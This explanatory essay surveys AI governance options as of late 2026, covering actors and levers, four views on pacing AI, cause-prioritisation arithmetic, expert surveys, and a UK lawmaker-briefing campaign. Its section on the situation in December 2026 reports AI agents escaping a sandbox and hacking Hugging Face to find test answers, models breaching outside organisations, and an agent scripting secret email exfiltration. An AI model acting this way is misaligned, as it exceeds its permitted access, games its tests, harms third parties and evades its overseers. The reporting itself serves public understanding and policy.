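# What can be done now to make advanced AI development go well: informing people, institutions and industry

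## Who can act on AI development now, and what they disagree about

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a handful of companies, most of them American, have competed to build increasingly capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI). Many people inside and outside these companies want to influence the outcome. They brief legislators, train officials, draft laws, inform the public, and press the companies to accept rules and outside checks. Each of these interventions (deliberate actions meant to change how people develop or govern AI) depends on a view of what could go wrong and who can prevent it.

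Much of this practical agenda goes back to a 2023 series on what people, companies and governments could do right away, which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote on his blog, Cold Takes. *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* is the part meant for almost anyone, and it addresses a reader's question, "What can I do to help?"

### Frontier AI, superintelligence and loss of control

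Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. A model at the frontier this year will be ordinary in two years, which makes it difficult for lawmakers to define whom a law covers.

Superintelligence is AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, and there is no agreed way to measure it. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how smart such systems may become relative to people. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, as the most promising basis for the thresholds, alongside other tests. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company regards perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. But comparing perplexity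 scores shows only which model predicts text better, not how far either surpasses people, which the proposed limits depend on.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and cannot be reliably corrected or shut down. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a United Nations scientific panel settled on nearly the same threshold in September: humans can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. News reports also use the phrase for single incidents that engineers ended within days. The distinction matters because the number of such incidents is a poor measure of how close anyone is to a permanent loss of control.

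### Why act before the technical problems are solved

Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable system will pursue the aims its developers intended, a problem researchers call alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what goes on inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. The first two are largely research problems, but the third is a decision that a board or a regulator can prepare for with what is known today, without waiting for researchers to solve alignment.

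Politics is also slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) observes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. It compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello. Legislators who wait for the science to settle before they start will probably finish too late. Karnofsky's reason is that a company that has agreed beforehand that certain evidence of safety is not good enough will find it harder to give in and accept that evidence when a valuable product is waiting.

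In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI newsletter writer thezvi complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing it, that careful work can make the risks very small. If care is not enough for systems far above human ability, audits and safety rules will do little more than gain time. That is still a reason to act early, though it favours more drastic action. An opposing objection is that rules written with too little knowledge will lock in the wrong remedy. This objection is strong against detailed technical requirements, but much weaker against a duty to report incidents or hiring officials who understand the subject.

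### The situation in December 2026

In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could find and exploit flaws in software. Some of them escaped the sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and believe the agents were looking for reference solutions to the test. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, OpenAI did not notice unusual activity until 19 July, six days after the last of those actions, and acknowledged its part on 21 July.

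In another case, which Anthropic disclosed at the end of July, its models breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had told investigators about more than 80 losses of control during testing but had made only 27 public. No court has tested the claim, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. Two days later OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider.

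Employees and leaders of the AI companies have called for restraint, but the companies' conduct has changed less than their language. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed in July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. On 12 September Amodei published a first essay calling for a slower pace, and the four biggest companies endorsed the idea within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). They repeated the call on 30 November. Anthropic has moved the main training run of its next model from November to January, but smaller-scale research continues, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) points out. The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic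 have both kept releasing frontier models since September.

Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that Washington had passed no new AI law eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. President Trump prefers what he calls self-policing, and in September he signed a voluntary accord with six chief executives. AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and that Trump responded by vowing to veto their bills. The new members take their seats in January 2027.

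### Actors and their levers

*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review published by the Institute for Law & AI, distinguishes the levers an actor holds from the pathways by which other people can influence how that actor uses them. Most people's only levers over frontier AI are a vote and perhaps some savings, so they have to work through actors who hold others.

Several of the examples below come from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that devoted a podcast episode to the new Congress; National Law Review's legal survey, *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*; and Newsroom America's summary of the election, *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Mynavi News' Japanese article *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the fullest account of Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's own measures. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)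 gives the fullest account of the current situation in Washington.

| Actor | Lever | A use of it in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it | Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research to improve the next one | Mynavi News |
| Their staff | Speak out, refuse work, resign | The resignation of the researcher Jacob Coxon built support in Congress for action | 80,000 Hours |
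| US Congress | Laws, budgets, confirmations, hearings, subpoenas | House Democrats asked five companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detection | National Law Review |
| President and federal agencies | Veto, enforcement, litigation, agreements with industry | The White House sent Congress a legislative framework in March | AP |
| US states | Their own laws and lawsuits | Laws in California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois set the baseline for compliance | National Law Review |
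| Other governments | Domestic law, treaties | The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact to keep humans in control | Ya Libnan |
| Testing and auditing bodies | Evidence about what systems can do and whether companies' claims hold | METR, an independent testing organisation, published a report bearing on how soon AI could automate AI research | 80,000 Hours |
| Media | Make inside information public | Axios reported that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think the strongest internal models unsafe to release | Ya Libnan |
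| Voters | Elections and local ballots | Voters in at least 38 jurisdictions approved bans or limits on data centres | Newsroom America |
| Donors | Money for campaigns and research | An advocacy group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign | AP |
| Investors | Capital, and the terms on which they supply it | Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November | UA.News |

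The companies can act fastest because they need nobody's permission to stop, but one that stops alone may fall behind its competitors. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals keep comparable standards. This is why large firms ask for laws that would restrict them, because those laws would bind their competitors too.

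Congress would find it hard to pass such a law. 80,000 Hours puts the Democrats at 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that blocks most bills. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so they would need eleven Republican senators and as many as forty Republican representatives. Without those votes, members can still attach provisions to spending and defence bills that a president can hardly refuse, hold up nominees, and question company staff under oath. Anyone planning to brief legislators in 2027 should probably focus on these powers first.

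Some headlines overstate how clearly voters pushed Congress to act on AI. Newsroom America reports the journalist Casey Newton's claim that voters gave a mandate to rein in the companies. AP lists high prices, the Iran war and corruption as issues in the same election, and 80,000 Hours ranks AI fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash. Still, in a September poll by AP and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Political spending did not obviously change that opinion. Newton writes that Musk, who spent nearly half a billion dollars in this election cycle, and the political funds backing AI got almost nothing for their money.

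### Four views of what "going well" requires

**An international halt.** Supporters of a halt argue that nobody should build entities more powerful than people unless someone can explain how people would keep power over them forever, a question that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put to an audience in November. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development, on the model of the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, and its director thinks a pause would give Congress time to write good law. These demands differ, since a ban on superintelligence would leave today's systems in use and perhaps some of their successors in development. Either would need other countries to join, or the work would move, so supporters favour treaties, the means to verify them, ban legislation and mass campaigning. Amodei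 argues that a halt is hard to achieve and undesirable. His first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), warns that not building AI would mean giving up its benefits or leaving it to authoritarian powers.

**A slower pace.** Here the aim is to hold back gains in capability until safety work catches up, and then go on. Amodei asks Congress for five things:

- companies assess risks before they train or use a frontier model internally, as well as before release, and publish serious incidents;
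- government or licensed outsiders test and audit the models;
- independent evaluators work inside the companies with access close to an employee's;
- a company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next one;
- safety standards rise with capability, and an authority can stop training or deployment that falls short.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human involvement. People who hold this view focus on briefing lawmakers, drafting such rules, supporting testing bodies and holding companies to their promises.

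Some critics share the worry but distrust the companies voicing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should police itself at all, and observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Thezvi considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate" and argues that the company's own racing induces others to race. These criticisms are reasons to put the five proposals into law, with someone other than the companies setting the thresholds, but they don't refute the proposals themselves.

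**Faster development under light rules.** Trump regards AI as critical to global competition and as an engine of the stock market. If AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, as Amodei forecasts, people would also die because of a pause. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of mandatory audits but small ones cannot. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the firms they bind. This charge is weaker than it looks because the plan covers only companies at or near the frontier. It would be stronger if Congress extended the rules to small models, as some safety advocates might want because they see risks in models that anyone can download and alter. This camp favours voluntary commitments, investment in infrastructure, a single light federal standard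 in place of the states' laws, and narrow statutes on matters such as child protection.

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes the underlying disagreement as one between a "competition" frame, which focuses on who builds powerful AI first, and a "caution" frame, which focuses on how a furious race could leave everyone worse off. He sees some merit in both, but fears that people overrate the competition frame because it is easier to understand.

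**AI as a normal technology.** Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise of the other camps' debate. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. Methods may improve quickly, but they expect organisations to take decades to absorb them, and people to keep control through ordinary means such as auditing and monitoring. They doubt that superintelligence is a useful basis for policy. They expect accidents, misuse and inequality, and want policy to build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. This includes incident reporting, protection for whistle-blowers, competition that includes openly available models, and stronger defences in areas such as software security. They oppose restricting AI to a few trusted firms because that concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

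The July breach partly fits this view. The agents got into Hugging Face through ordinary software flaws that ordinary security work can fix. But nobody had told them to go there, and the company running them took days to notice, which gives reason to doubt routine oversight. People will weigh these two facts differently depending on how much more capable they expect the next agents to be.

Someone undecided among the four views can start with incident reporting and whistle-blower protection. Narayanan and Kapoor support both, as do many who want a slower pace, and 80,000 Hours sees signs that both might win large majorities in Congress. There is no similar agreement about the power to stop a training run. Those who want a slower pace consider it the central part of any law, campaigners for a halt would use it at once, and the administration has opposed binding safety mandates of any kind.

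## Choosing an action: tracing its effects before spending on it

Someone whose goal is incident reporting still has to choose how to work for it, for example by briefing legislators, paying lawyers for whistle-blowers, or building a body that tests models. It makes sense to start with the quickest check, which is to write down how each action would work. This takes an afternoon and will rule out some plans before anyone spends longer estimating how much good and harm they could do.

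### The causal chain and its weakest link

A causal chain is the written sequence of steps by which an intervention would reach its final effect. Take a fund that pays for lawyers for whistle-blowers at AI companies. For the fund to make anyone safer, five things have to happen:

1. an employee sees a serious danger that the company is hiding;
2. the employee hears of the fund and trusts it;
3. the lawyers find a lawful way to disclose the danger;
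4. the disclosure reaches an official with authority over the company;
5. the official makes the company change course.

Each step gets a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the five probabilities gives the chance that the fund works. Five steps at 70% give about 17%. Four steps at 90% and one at 10% give less than 7%. In the second case, doubling the weak step's probability doubles the total, while making one of the strong steps certain raises it by only a ninth. The probabilities will be guesses, but they show where effort would help most.

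The fifth step looks weakest for this fund in Washington, which has passed no new AI law. It looks stronger in California, whose attorney general is already suing OpenAI. The fund might therefore gain more from lawyers who know Californian law than from advertising to more employees. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Why we look at the limiting factor instead of the problem scale* similarly argues that all organisations eventually hit some limit on their growth, and that the size of a problem is a poor guide to how promising the work is.

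Many plans leave out the steps between an activity and the outcome it is meant to produce. In 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people it thought knowledgeable, and 107 replied. The survey asked about 53 goals more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. In global health, cheaper malaria vaccines would be a goal of this kind. A plan without such a goal probably leaves out the steps in between.

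It also helps to write beside each step the beliefs it depends on. *Advanced AI Governance* sorts such beliefs into technical ones (how fast AI will advance, how hard alignment is), beliefs about who will build and use the systems, and beliefs about when and how anyone can govern them. Much disagreement over plans comes from differences in these beliefs. Two people who argue about the whistle-blower fund may really disagree about whether a dangerous system would show signs of trouble before it was too late.

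### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

To compare problems, 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses scale, neglectedness, solvability and personal fit. Most other writers call solvability tractability. An essay critical of the framework, *Against neglectedness*, sets out the definitions as fractions:

- Scale is the good done, divided by the percentage of the problem solved.
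- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved, divided by the percentage increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources, divided by the resources added, such as one more person.

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done by one more person. If 100 people work on a problem and doubling their number would solve a tenth of it, one more person is a 1% increase and would solve very roughly 0.1% of the problem. If 1,000 people already work on it, one more would solve about 0.01%. 80,000 Hours now defines solvability by the effect of such a doubling, which might remove 10% to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, but only another 1% where progress is slow.

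The arithmetic works best when each doubling solves about the same share of the problem, so that every extra person achieves less than the one before. Politics often works differently. With 56 Democrats in the Senate, winning over three Republicans isn't enough to end a filibuster, but winning over a fourth is. Earlier work makes the next effort more valuable in this case, so a preference for neglected work would lead to the wrong choice. The EA Forum's entry *ITN framework* reports that Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder replaced neglectedness with "leverage" for this reason. Leverage describes how existing work raises or lowers the value of more work.

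Estimates also go wrong when the boundaries of the problem shift, an error that *ITN 201* describes. Someone might include every danger from AI when estimating scale, then include only the few people who draft model bills for state legislatures when estimating resources. Drafting these bills then looks both enormous in scale and neglected. Either boundary would work if the estimate used it for both scale and resources.

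*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. The criticism partly applies to AI policy, where an area may be neglected because earlier attempts failed. Neglectedness is a reason to examine an action closely, but a weak reason to fund it before anyone has traced its likely effects.

### What experts agree on, and what that proves

Tractability is the hardest of these factors to judge, and people often turn to surveys of experts. The best-known early survey is *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Schuett and colleagues invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what the companies should do, and 51 replied. On average, 85.2% agreed with a statement and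 4.6% disagreed. Agreement reached 98% for testing models for dangerous capabilities, assessing risks before release and having third parties audit models.

Support was lowest for notifying other companies before releasing a powerful model (0.4 on a scale from −2 to 2), avoiding sudden jumps in capability (0.6) and letting companies scrutinise each other (0.7). Company staff supported the list as a whole more than academics did (1.54 against 1.16), but they gave less support to pausing development when tests reveal dangerous capabilities (1.4 against 1.9 among everyone else) and to notifying a government before release (0.5 against 1.5 among academics). Neither of these last two gaps was statistically significant, with only 25 company staff and 13 academics in the sample, but they suggest that company staff are less enthusiastic about practices that would restrain their employer.

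Respondents to the survey in *Towards best practices in AGI safety* took a median of 11 minutes to respond to statements that mostly didn't specify when or how a company should act. The Unjournal commissioned two outside reviews for its *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety*. One reviewer objected that the items capture agreement in principle and skip the trade-offs. The other pointed out that some statements came from the companies' own practices, which their staff then endorsed.

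In 2024 another team asked the more useful question of whether particular measures would work. Its 76 specialists judged a wide range of 27 measures both effective against large-scale risks and technically feasible. More recent results are less encouraging. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, used the Delphi method to survey 24 American experts over several rounds in January and February 2025. The panel rated incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, as the most promising of 11 categories. It rated mandatory audits and standards among the least promising, and it became more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on.

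In Schuett's survey, 98% of respondents wanted third-party audits, while the RAND panel rated compulsory audits near the bottom. Both results can be right, because Schuett's respondents said what a responsible company should do, and the RAND panel judged whether a legal measure was desirable and whether the country could adopt it. This matters to a funder because an audit body that works by agreement with companies fits both results, while one that needs a federal mandate fits only Schuett's.

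A larger Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), drew on 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. The summary in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also reports what they expected if organisations and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Five risks would stay above 10%, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power, and all 24 would stay above 5%. "Catastrophic" covers a financial loss of more than $100 billion as well as a million deaths, so these figures are less alarming than they look. The experts judged all the efforts together, so their estimates can't be used to choose between measures.

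The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* polled 59 attendees of an invitation-only summit in February 2026. It asked them which of 14 sub-fields most needed significantly more resources, and they favoured advocacy, policy, pressure on companies, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth. One critic replied that the attendees represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject, and that the organisers had given them memos arguing for some of the conclusions they then reached. The organisers accepted that the effect exists but thought it was small.

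Agreement among experts shows that people who know the field see no obvious objection to a measure, and it helps anyone who has to defend the measure in public. It is much weaker evidence of how well the measure works, because hardly anyone has tested such measures. A governance specialist interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet". Until those studies exist, a consensus mostly reflects arguments that the experts have all read.

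### How an action can backfire

**Warning people about AI can lead some of them to speed it up.** People who hear that AI could overpower humanity also learn how much power it might give whoever controls it. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, writes in *What would actually reduce AI risk* that most people who grasp AI's power and act on it are working to speed it up. He estimates that more than 100,000 people are doing this, compared with thousands who work full-time on reducing the risks.

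People who feared AI have founded laboratories to develop it, and whether this helped is disputed. OpenAI's founders, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, cited the dangers of AI when they started it in 2015, and in 2021 a group of its former staff founded Anthropic with safety as the stated purpose. Critics say this put two more companies at the front of the AI race. Defenders reply that others would have built the same systems with less care, and that safety researchers need access to the strongest models. Evidence won't settle the argument, because nobody can observe what would have happened without these companies.

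Since Anthropic's stock-market listing, few investors still need telling that AI is powerful, so campaigners today can worry less that their warnings will attract investment. But a warning to governments that focuses on what a rival country could do with AI may persuade officials to race, whereas a warning about losing control of AI systems describes a problem that every country shares.

**Testing AI systems can speed up their development.** In 2023 a programme officer at Open Philanthropy wanted to fund better tests of what AI systems can do. She thought the results might attract investment and help developers improve their models, though she expected the benefits to outweigh this. She was wary of the "unilateralist's curse": when any one of many people can take an action that affects everybody, the most optimistic person takes it, even if most of the others think it harmful. So before launching,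 she wrote to 47 experienced people in the field. Of the 30 who answered, 25 were positive or leaned positive, one leaned negative and four had no idea. Eleven had felt torn at first.

Few funders check their plans as carefully as the one who polled people about hers. But a commenter objected that this influential funder had chosen the sample herself, stated her preferred plan in the first line, and not made the answers anonymous. An outsider should run such a poll.

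**Tests can falsely reassure people.** One of the four undecided respondents feared that the tests would miss the real dangers and that, even if they worked, nobody had a workable plan for a bad result. Todd's answer to the second problem is to agree beforehand on red lines, which are dangerous behaviours that trigger a prepared response, such as switching off the model. The first problem has no such remedy, but a testing body can at least publish what its tests could not have detected.

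**Early rules can lock in bad standards.** For new laws and institutions, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends reauthorisation clauses, which make a measure lapse unless legislators renew it. It cites the precedent of Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network. Intelsat began under interim agreements, which helped to bring other countries in. Negotiations on permanent agreements opened after five years, and those agreements took effect four years later. But reauthorisation clauses can also let good rules lapse. If Congress and the president were at odds, opponents could end a safety law just by blocking its renewal. For duties that few people expect to regret, a compulsory review by a fixed date seems better, with the law staying in force meanwhile.

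**Safety measures can concentrate power.** They could do so through the regulatory capture that Sacks fears, or through a single national project, which, as Todd notes, could gain undue power and would have no backup if it went wrong. Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) lists concentration of power among the effects that should be considered in designing any measure. According to the paper, measures are also less targeted the further upstream they act. A limit on computing power, for instance, restricts harmless uses along with dangerous ones, while a rule about one use affects only that use.

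**A cause can become partisan.** Democrats will run Congress from January, and they are tempted to treat AI safety as their own issue. If Republican voters come to see it that way, a bill will have more trouble getting the Republican votes it needs in the Senate. This is an inference, since nobody has measured the effect for AI. A large bill does need a party behind it to get time on the floor, which is the usual argument for accepting a partisan cause. But incident reporting and whistle-blower protection already have some support in both parties, and they would lose little by having a sponsor from each.

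**Projects can take people from better ones.** The broad view in the memos at the February summit was that the field is shorter of talent than of money. A new organisation may therefore hire staff away from others, in which case the grant that funds it achieves less than it seems to. One attendee thought that most training fellowships in AI safety act as internship programmes for the AI companies.

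### Actions that still help if one is wrong

Given so many ways to do harm, Todd prefers actions that help, or at least do roughly no harm, on many views of AI. Among those he looks for the most neglected relative to their potential, especially in the most dangerous scenarios. His eleven priorities are, in brief:

1. speed up research on aligning AI and on containing systems that turn out misaligned, before AI itself accelerates;
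2. establish what AI can already do, through third-party tests and tracking of computing power;
3. agree on red lines and emergency plans, including an off-switch;
4. prepare an international slow-down;
5. keep any one company or country from dominating, and work towards a treaty that shares the benefits;
6. protect frontier models from theft;
7. remove the worst risks from engineered pandemics;
8. prepare for later questions, such as how to treat digital minds and who may claim resources in space;
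9. prepare to use AI for all of this work;
10. inform the public and train more people;
11. improve the list.

Read strictly, the rule favours bland actions over decisive ones. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that loss of control is near and that the danger is overstated. A contested action does 10 units of good in the first case and 2 units of harm in the second, so its expected value is 4. An uncontroversial action does 1 unit of good in either case. Someone following the strict rule would choose the uncontroversial action and give up three quarters of the expected good.

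Todd's list is bolder than that, partly because he gives weight to the worst scenarios and partly because he proposes preparing for contested actions. He asks people to work out how a slow-down could be verified and to start talks with Chinese researchers, so that a plan exists when politicians want one. He doesn't ask for an indefinite pause, but he thinks that one extra year when AI begins to improve itself could greatly reduce the risk with little downside.

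But preparation isn't neutral either. A working system for verifying a slow-down makes one more likely, which the administration's allies would count as a harm. Plans also need someone to campaign for them eventually, and if donors fund only preparation, the plans will go unused. And Todd looked for agreement among the people he most respects in the field, which leaves out most of those who see AI as a normal technology.

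His priorities differ in how well they fit the four views of what "going well" requires. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses and stockpiling protective equipment fit all four easily, because they would be worth having even if AI stalled tomorrow. Independent testing does nearly as well, at least while it stays voluntary. An off-switch for the world's AI chips does badly with anyone who worries about who would control it. In general, measures that strengthen defences fit more of the views than measures that restrict somebody.

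The rule suits a foundation whose trustees disagree, or a public body that needs the trust of both parties. It is too cautious for someone who has studied the objections and remains convinced. A better test for that person is whether the harm could be undone if they turned out to be wrong. A failed campaign for a temporary pause mostly wastes effort and goodwill, but the weights of a dangerous model can't be taken back once they are published.

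### Timing and fit

Some actions lose their value within months, and others can wait, so it helps to ask what would be lost by starting a year later. For example, new members of Congress choose their staff and committees once. A training programme can begin in any year, but a later start delays its graduates.

Expert forecasts are of limited help here. The RAND panel thought comprehensive federal action against catastrophic risks unlikely for five to ten years, and no such law has passed so far. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert in 2026 gave a 25% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. That was an export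 control and not quite the event in the question, but it shows how suddenly an executive can act even when the legislature does not, which is a reason to draft measures before a policy window opens.

Personal fit, the last factor in the 80,000 Hours framework, often decides between actions that score similarly on the other factors. A former Senate aide will get meetings that a better-informed engineer won't. Fit matters for organisations too, so a funder should ask who exactly will do the work. The summit attendee who criticised the fellowships also thought that bringing in experienced people, who can found and lead organisations, was much more important than bringing in juniors.

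### A foundation with three applicants

A foundation might have to choose one of three groups to support: a team that briefs legislators, a laboratory that tests public messages about AI, or a body that audits AI companies. All three address the same problem, so its scale doesn't help the foundation choose.

| | Briefing team | Message laboratory | Audit body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Members learn about the risk, back a provision and pass it; companies comply | Tests find a message that works; campaigners use it; voters care more; legislators respond | A company grants access; auditors find a fault; someone makes the company fix it |
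| Weakest link | From an informed member to a vote that matters | From a finding to a campaign that uses it | Access, and someone with the power to act |
| Likeliest harm | Only one party listens | The message advertises AI's power | A clean report hides what the tests missed |
| If AI proves a normal technology | Useful if members learn how AI works, less so if they learn one bill | Little use | Still useful |
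| Cost of a year's delay | High, as the new Congress is about to sit | Low, unless a campaign is waiting | Moderate, as skilled auditors take time to recruit |

The message laboratory comes last. Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so a message that worries more people would add little. Learning what makes voters rank AI above prices as an issue would be more useful, but only once a campaign has agreed to use the findings.

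To choose between the other two, the foundation should ask the audit body for a signed agreement in which a frontier company grants access and lets the auditors publish what they find. If the audit body can provide one, it is the better choice, because its work is worthwhile under more views of AI and doesn't depend on a vote in Congress. If it can't, its plan fails at the weakest step, and the briefing team should get the grant, on condition that it meets with offices of both parties. Costs could still reverse this order.

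The briefing team could also make outside auditors less dependent on the companies' permission by making legal safe harbours for researchers one of its first requests. Romanosky and colleagues suggest these safe harbours, which would protect people who test AI systems in good faith from being sued for it. Such a provision is short and needs no new agency.

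## Briefing legislators: the steps, and what one campaign achieved

A new briefing team can borrow much of its method from ControlAI, a UK non-profit that campaigns against developing superintelligence. Its staff had no contacts among British legislators when they began writing to them in late 2024. Sixteen months later, 125 had signed ControlAI's statement, and in September 2026 one of its supporters in the House of Commons introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. The government has declined to back the bill.

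### From a cold message to a bill

García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes her work as one of ControlAI's policy advisers. In outline, the programme runs like this:

1. Write to every legislator. García Martínez first looked for people with an interest in AI, but that was slow and reached few of them. Cold messages cost little, and more people accepted than she had expected.
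2. Keep following up, always kindly. Silence usually means a full inbox. Nobody got angry with her, and some thanked her.
3. Prepare. Hansard, the searchable record of debates, shows what a member has already said about AI.
4. Meet for 45 minutes, usually with two advisers present.
5. Make one clear request, which is to sign a public statement.
6. Ask which colleague might be interested, and for an introduction if that person is hard to reach.
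7. Help the signer to do something in public, such as writing an article, calling a debate or tabling an amendment.

Legislators accept briefings partly because they have so few staff. An MP typically has three to five, many of whom deal mainly with constituents, and some members of the House of Lords have none. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85% of the people she met knew AI mainly from occasionally using a chatbot. Several told her that technology firms often lobby them about AI's benefits, and that they were glad to hear from someone who dealt with the risks.

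ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* explains that signers also allow their name and face to appear on the campaign's website. It first says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. It then says that specialised AI helps growth and public services, calls superintelligence a threat to national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. The drafting is shrewd because members can sign without personally predicting extinction or, if they are Labour, opposing their own party's promise.

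The same wording makes it harder to tell what a signatory supports. Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success for her would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. Some people who want a halt would consider that a step backwards.

A few supporters have reached the last step. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, argued in a commentary for the defence institute RUSI that no state has an interest in a technology nobody can control, and compared the danger with nuclear weapons (Browne, 2026). Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* makes a similar case, citing warnings from MI5's director general and the UK's AI Security Institute. The House of Lords has held two debates on the subject, and in March 2026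 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled an amendment on emergency shutdown. In September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* confirms that ControlAI drafted it.

### Inside the 45 minutes

García Martínez relies on other people's authority to introduce extinction risk. An unknown campaigner who opens with "AI poses an extinction risk" will be asked how, and has to prove it alone, so she reads out the 2023 statement on extinction and hands over the list of people who signed it. She explains that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are two of the scientists most responsible for modern AI, and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Members scan the page and sometimes remark that even Bill Gates is there. She then explains what worries the signatories. For loss of control, she cites official sources,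 such as a 2025 speech in which Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, called it catastrophic.

Citing famous people gets a legislator to listen, but it doesn't settle the question. Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who see AI as a normal technology, could brief the same legislator the next day and reject the first briefing's premise. The legislator will find it easier to trust an adviser who has already mentioned this disagreement.

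Some members reply that chief executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* makes the same charge, referring to Sam Altman's "fear-based marketing". García Martínez considers the concern fair but answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some company staff were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to criticise their employers. Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* reports a similar case from September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two colleagues who still work there publicly agreed that they fear human extinction.

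This answer deals with motives. But sincere people can be wrong, so the adviser also needs evidence about the systems themselves.

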